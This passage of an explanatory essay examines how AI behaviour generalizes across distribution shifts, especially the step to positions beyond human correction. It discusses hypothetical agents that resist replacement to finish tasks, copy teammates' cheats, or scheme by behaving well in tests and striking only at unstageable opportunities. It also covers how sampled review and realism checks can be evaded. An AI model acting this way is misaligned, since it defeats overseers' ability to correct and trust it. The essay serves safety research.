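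That reply makes the argument hard to test. It also means that failures in today's models would not confirm the argument. Soares admits that people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if we gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance what those levels are.

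The experiments so far support neither general claim. The CoinRun agent showed that a system can keep its skills, in this case running and jumping, while pursuing the wrong goal. Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct when it acted as an agent, so good behavior can carry over to acts it was not trained on. But neither experiment covers the case the argument is about, because the researchers supplied the new situation and neither system invented new options for itself.

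Developers who can't forecast how a system would use an option may still be able to withhold it. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats an AI's motivations and its options as separate things for people to control. A coding assistant that hasn't been given access to the payroll system won't alter anyone's salary, whatever its aims. This forecast holds only while the assistant lacks the skill to get in by a route nobody thought to close.

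## Which kind of shift a change in an AI system's situation is

Giving a coding assistant a password is clearly a capability-unlocking shift, but most changes in an AI system's situation are harder to classify. Suppose a company has tested an assistant on one-hour jobs and now wants it to run projects that last a month. Its inputs, the acts open to it and the rules it should follow may all change together. Four questions help to separate these effects:

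1. Did situations like this occur in the evidence?
2. Do the goals that fit the evidence call for different acts here?
3. Has the standard of right conduct changed?
4. Are there acts that were not available before?

If similar situations have occurred before, a forecaster can reweight the old results. If only milder versions have occurred, the forecaster can extend a curve by about one step. Both methods can fail if several goals fit the evidence and the new situation is the first in which they call for different acts. A new standard changes whether the system's conduct is right, but it can change what the system does only if the system learns of it. If an act is newly available, there is no record of the system choosing or refusing it.

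### Six changes

The table gives typical answers for six changes.

| Change | Similar situations in the evidence? | Do the goals call for different acts? | New standard? | New acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new user population | Usually some | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Longer tasks | Only shorter ones | Sometimes, and abruptly | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Work beside other agents | Not if it worked alone | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
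| Cases the instructions don't cover | Often | Often | Nobody has set one | Seldom |
| Higher stakes | Only lower ones | Depends on the goals | Sometimes | Seldom |
| A position beyond correction | No | Depends on the goals | No | Yes |

Carlsmith gives an easy example of a new user population, fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Suppose an AI never encountered a Dolphins fan in training. It could always press a button there for extra computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers trained it not to. To predict whether it will press the button when it first encounters a Dolphins fan, the developers can leave fans of some other teams out of training and then test the AI with them.

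If the fans of exactly one of the league's 32 teams would lead the AI to press the button, developers who left one randomly chosen team untested would have only a 1 in 32 chance of missing the problem. Other new groups may be less like the old ones. A chatbot that aims to help may behave like one that aims for approval when users check the answers, but differently when users enjoy flattery. The standard can also change, since a medicine sold over the counter in one country may need a prescription in another.

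Task length is a graded shift, but long tasks produce little evidence. Carlsmith notes that developers may be able to run only a few tasks that take many months. If an AI behaves well in all of 20 three-month tasks, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

An agent that has always worked alone has no record of teamwork, though the experiments on copied cheating show that a developer can create one before release. Working in a team also makes new actions possible, such as asking another agent to do something the first agent is not allowed to do itself. The developer may not have decided which requests from other agents the agent should obey.

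Cases that the instructions don't cover often look ordinary. Suppose a company tells its sales agent to be honest. The agent may have learned to avoid false statements, or to avoid misleading people. Either way, it gives the same answers to direct questions. But if a customer draws a false conclusion from a true answer, only an agent that learned to avoid misleading people will correct it.

Carlsmith argues that an AI guided by "schmonesty", his name for a concept that nearly matches honesty, could still be safe. Two people may disagree about honesty in strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in the unusual case that actually comes up. He compares this to image classifiers, which usually recognize new pictures of cats even though they misclassify some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

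The comparison is a good reply to the claim that every imperfect concept leads to disaster. It is less convincing for an agent that plans, because a classifier doesn't choose its pictures, while an agent under pressure to make a sale may look for acts that its rule fails to forbid. Carlsmith counts this among the main problems with such rules. An AI with a strong aversion to lying might find a way to seize power without lying.

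He also prefers to give such a rule a finite weight, because an absolute rule may make the AI obsessed with avoiding any chance of breaking it. But a large enough gain could then outweigh the rule. As in the earlier threshold example, perfect conduct with payments of $50 to $50,000 may give no warning of what would happen at $5 million. Higher stakes can also change what counts as correct conduct, because a manager may want the agent to ask permission for the largest payment but not for the smallest.

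### When a small change separates two goals

Suppose the company replaces its agents with a newer version every 30 days, and each agent starts its task on the first day. The company has tested tasks lasting one, seven and 21 days. Its agent may aim to follow instructions, including an instruction to hand over its work, or it may aim to finish whatever it has started. An agent with either aim would have acted the same way in all these tests.

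The next task takes 40 days. An agent that follows instructions will hand over its work on day 30, but one that aims to finish the task has a reason to delay its replacement. The task is less than twice as long as the last one, a much smaller proportional increase than the step from one day to seven. So a gradual change in the inputs abruptly changes what an agent must do to finish the task. Further tests at 24 and 28 days would add to the good record without revealing which aim the agent has.

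To find the break, a forecaster has to think about what happens on day 30 and which goals it would affect. The company can then test the agent's response early by announcing the replacement halfway through a one-day task. If the agent resists, the company has learned this with little at stake. If the agent hands over its work, that is some evidence that it would do the same in the 40-day task, although an agent might give up a day's work more easily than a month's.

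### Generalization without room for mistakes

The company can stage an early replacement because it can undo whatever goes wrong, but it can't stage a situation where nobody could correct the AI any more, such as one where the AI controls the computers it runs on and every means of shutting it down.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed at escaping human control, and "safe inputs" for those in which it could not. The argument has three premises:

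- People will rely, at least in part, on the AI's motives to make it reject dangerous options.
- They can't directly test whether it will reject a real option of this kind without giving it the chance to take it.
- If it takes the option and succeeds, they can't fix the mistake and try again.

The evidence therefore has to come from safe inputs. Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless. Engineers have got some hard things right on the first attempt that mattered, such as the moon landing. The AI also only has to reject the dangerous options it will actually meet, not every imaginable one.

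He lists five things that make the problem harder. Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI behaved well, for example when it does complicated work in a field they don't understand. They may recognize bad behavior but fail to train it away. They can't show the AI some harmless situations in advance, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The AI may be trying to mislead its testers. Finally, people understand little of what goes on inside it.

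There are also fewer safe tests as the AI's abilities grow. Even a long conversation with a system that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why even an AI that follows instructions on every safe input, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, might behave differently on dangerous ones. A better chance of gaining power increases the incentive to seek it. A wider range of options may show that the AI's earlier refusals were shallow. If the AI has also become more intelligent, new ideas may change its concepts or its ethics. He adds that the most important reasons could be ones nobody has thought of yet.

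Developers can study milder versions of these changes, as they could with the football fans. But the calculation for the 32 teams assumed that the untested group was chosen at random. Developers leave some options untested because they are dangerous, and the danger may be what changes the AI's behavior. Success with every safe option is then much weaker evidence about the dangerous ones. Carlsmith accepts that safe versions of "power corrupts" may leave out something that matters.

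### Why a test might never reproduce the step

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* bases an argument about tests on this difficulty. A test has to be safe, so testers must limit the harm the AI can do in it. A useful release can't be equally safe, because the AI needs some power to affect the world. This difference remains however realistic the test is, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could look for signs of it.

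An AI that intends to misbehave doesn't have to recognize every test. It can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it finds an opportunity that no tester could have staged. Comparing its behavior in a fake test and a fake release may not show how well it can tell tests from real opportunities, because the fake release would also have to be safe and the AI could correctly identify both as tests.

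The argument shows that the two kinds of situation always differ, but to conclude that the AI's behavior depends on the difference, we must also assume that the AI can detect it and has a goal that makes detecting it worthwhile. The post is about AIs that may be scheming, and a scheming AI has such a goal by definition. The post also grants that "safe" and "dangerous" are matters of degree in practice.

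The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI, argues more broadly in *The Problem* that many problems in aligning a superintelligence don't naturally appear in weaker, "passively safe" systems, so people will have to solve them on the first critical try.

In the comments on *The Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However much experience people gain with a baby dragon, they have to apply it correctly the first time to an adult that can burn the city down. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, because their only evidence still comes from a dragon that couldn't defeat them.

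Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the two situations can differ and still be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that good behavior will probably fail once an AI has dangerous options, one has to say what about those options would make it fail. Shlegeris's own answer is that the AI may be working against its developers, in which case their chance of noticing a problem is closely tied to the AI's chance of success. If the AI isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect failure at that point.

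Another commenter compares cars with satellites. A crash test is strong evidence about a car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the tested car. Engineers can test a satellite's parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity, and some parts may fail only after years in space. Neither example covers the possibility that an AI system might behave well in a test in order to be deployed.

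Yudkowsky answers Shlegeris with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change on the way to dangerous AI. Half of them have earlier parallels that people notice, and people foresee half of the rest, which leaves six surprises. He doubts that even two thirds of the safety measures people had developed would then hold, and says that two thirds would not be enough.

Whether two thirds is enough depends on how the measures work together. If six measures each hold with probability 2/3, independently of one another, and safety requires all six, the chance of success is about 9%. If any one of them is enough, it is about 99.9%. But an AI that was looking for a way past the measures could defeat several of them for the same reason, so their failures wouldn't be independent. We therefore can't conclude much from these numbers until we know whether the AI is trying to get past the measures.

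### More realistic tests

Developers could make the step smaller by giving the AI a fake option that it believes is real. If this always worked, they could observe its choice safely. Carlsmith thinks they can't count on it, because a more intelligent AI may see through the deception. Some opportunities, such as those that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, may also be much easier to recognize as fake than to fake well.

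Tests can become more convincing. Two changes described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, rewriting implausible scenarios and using a classifier for realism, both reduced how often models recognized a test. The result covers ten models, but it can't show how a model would react to a real chance of escaping control.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes using people to check the tests:

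1. Build one environment that closely resembles the planned tests and another with the real powers of a release, such as access to the internet and a computing cluster.
2. Let trusted experts, with AI help, explore both and try to tell which is which.
3. Train a classifier on records of what they did and saw, since a language model may spot patterns in text that people miss.
4. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, infer that an AI of roughly expert ability probably can't either.

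This method avoids having to release an AI to find out whether it would recognize that it had been released. Its main gap is that the experts do all the exploring, whereas an AI might use its own skill at reading small clues to decide where to look next. According to the post, the method probably won't work for AI well beyond human ability, and success would not rule out scheming.

A reader of that post raises the further difficulty that a released AI would encounter far more settings than experts would examine. If one release setting in a million contained something that no test could imitate, experts who examined 10,000 randomly chosen settings would have a 99% chance of seeing none of these. Over a billion uses, the AI would encounter about 1,000 of them, and it would need only one.

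Another proposal, from Carlsmith, would remove the difference between an AI's training inputs and those in its real work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that this is plausible but not inevitable, because developers could keep training an AI on its real work and review a random sample of it. The unreviewed cases might be dangerous only because nobody is checking them, and the AI could not tell them from the reviewed ones.

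Reviewing a random sample of all cases is an excellent way to get evidence from situations similar to the unreviewed ones. But suppose reviewers check 1% of a million tasks, and the AI misbehaves in one task in 10,000. They have a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad case, and about 99 of the roughly 100 bad cases will go unreviewed. That may be acceptable for minor cheating. If a single bad act could make the AI impossible to correct, however, the reviewers would have only a 1% chance of checking that task, and even then they would have to step in before the act took effect.

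### Practice on weaker systems

In the comments on *The Problem*, Shlegeris also defends learning from weaker AIs. He thinks that if developers found methods that reliably stopped one kind of misconduct, and those methods kept working as AIs slowly improved enough to replace AI researchers, the methods would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Yudkowsky points to models that were already cheating on coding tasks, and asks how many new failures people would have to see before they expected another.

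Shlegeris's argument has four premises: (1) bad motives become visible while the AI is still too weak to succeed, (2) people notice them, (3) the remedies keep working as the AI gets stronger, and (4) developers take the time to do all this. MIRI disputes the first premise, and Yudkowsky disputes the last two. Shlegeris replies that he is discussing what would happen if progress were gradual, not predicting that companies will be careful. So part of the dispute is about how companies will behave rather than how AI systems generalize.

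The best reply is that the step from a weak AI to a strong one is itself a distribution shift. A remedy that works on a weak AI may fail on a stronger one long before the AI can do great damage. Results from current models give this some support, because behavior can change a lot between versions. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied its teammates' cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did in Vaid's tests. This change was an improvement, but someone extrapolating from the older model would not have predicted it.

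Carlsmith proposes that developers increase an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it those options. In his example, a kind person gets the chance to kill you and take your money. That person's conduct is easier to predict if they haven't first been given an intelligence-enhancing drug.

If an AI's abilities grow before it gets dangerous options, people can survive a failure caused by the growth. They still have to give the AI those options later, but they will have evidence about the same AI instead of a weaker one. Keeping the two steps apart gets harder as AIs improve and safe tests become scarcer. Carlsmith thinks some growth in ability may have to coincide with the step to dangerous options anyway.

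He also rejects the idea of a single leap from today's systems to a superintelligence. Each generation only has to be safe enough to help people with the next. But each time AI systems gain a new set of dangerous options, there is again no room for mistakes. Ten steps with a 1% risk each add up to a risk of almost 10%, so dividing a leap with a 10% risk into ten such steps gains almost nothing. Smaller steps help if people learn enough between them to push the risk of each one well below 1%.

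### What the evidence settles

Developers can usually find out whether similar situations occurred before by comparing records of tests with records of use. The comparison is less certain if the model was trained on more text than anyone can search, or if the model detects a difference that the developers don't. Developers can also list new tools and permissions. New skills are harder to list because an AI might deliberately perform badly in tests.

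Evidence about the system can't show whether the standard of right conduct has changed. The people who set the standard have to say whether it has. In the sales agent's case, the company has to decide whether the agent counts as "honest" if a customer reaches a false conclusion.

Developers can check whether the goals that fit the evidence call for different acts, but only for the goals they think of. If every goal they list calls for the same act, they can forecast that act without knowing which goal is right, though a goal missing from the list may call for something else.

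Whether it matters to an AI that people can no longer correct it depends on the AI's goal. MIRI argues, much as Soares does, that an AI with almost any long-term goal has reasons to prevent people from shutting it down or changing that goal. It expects very capable AIs to have such goals, because long and difficult projects require persistence in the face of obstacles. To an AI with such a goal, it makes a great difference whether people can still control it.

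An AI that cares only about its current short task has much less to gain from seizing power, because power takes time to acquire and use. Carlsmith thinks such AIs could do a lot of useful work, including watching other AIs for suspicious behavior. He accepts that people will also want AIs that pursue results over years. Such an AI might pursue those results only because its instructions say to, and stop when the instructions change. Even an AI with a long-term aim of its own might not try to seize power if it were averse enough to the act itself or to the risk of failing.

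All these AIs could have the same spotless record on safe inputs. If an AI's aims give it no reason to seize power, moving to a position where it can't be corrected may be much like meeting the first Dolphins fan. But the same move is a proxy-distinguishing shift for an AI that has a long-term aim and no strong aversion to seizing power, and that AI may have behaved well because it was waiting for this opportunity.
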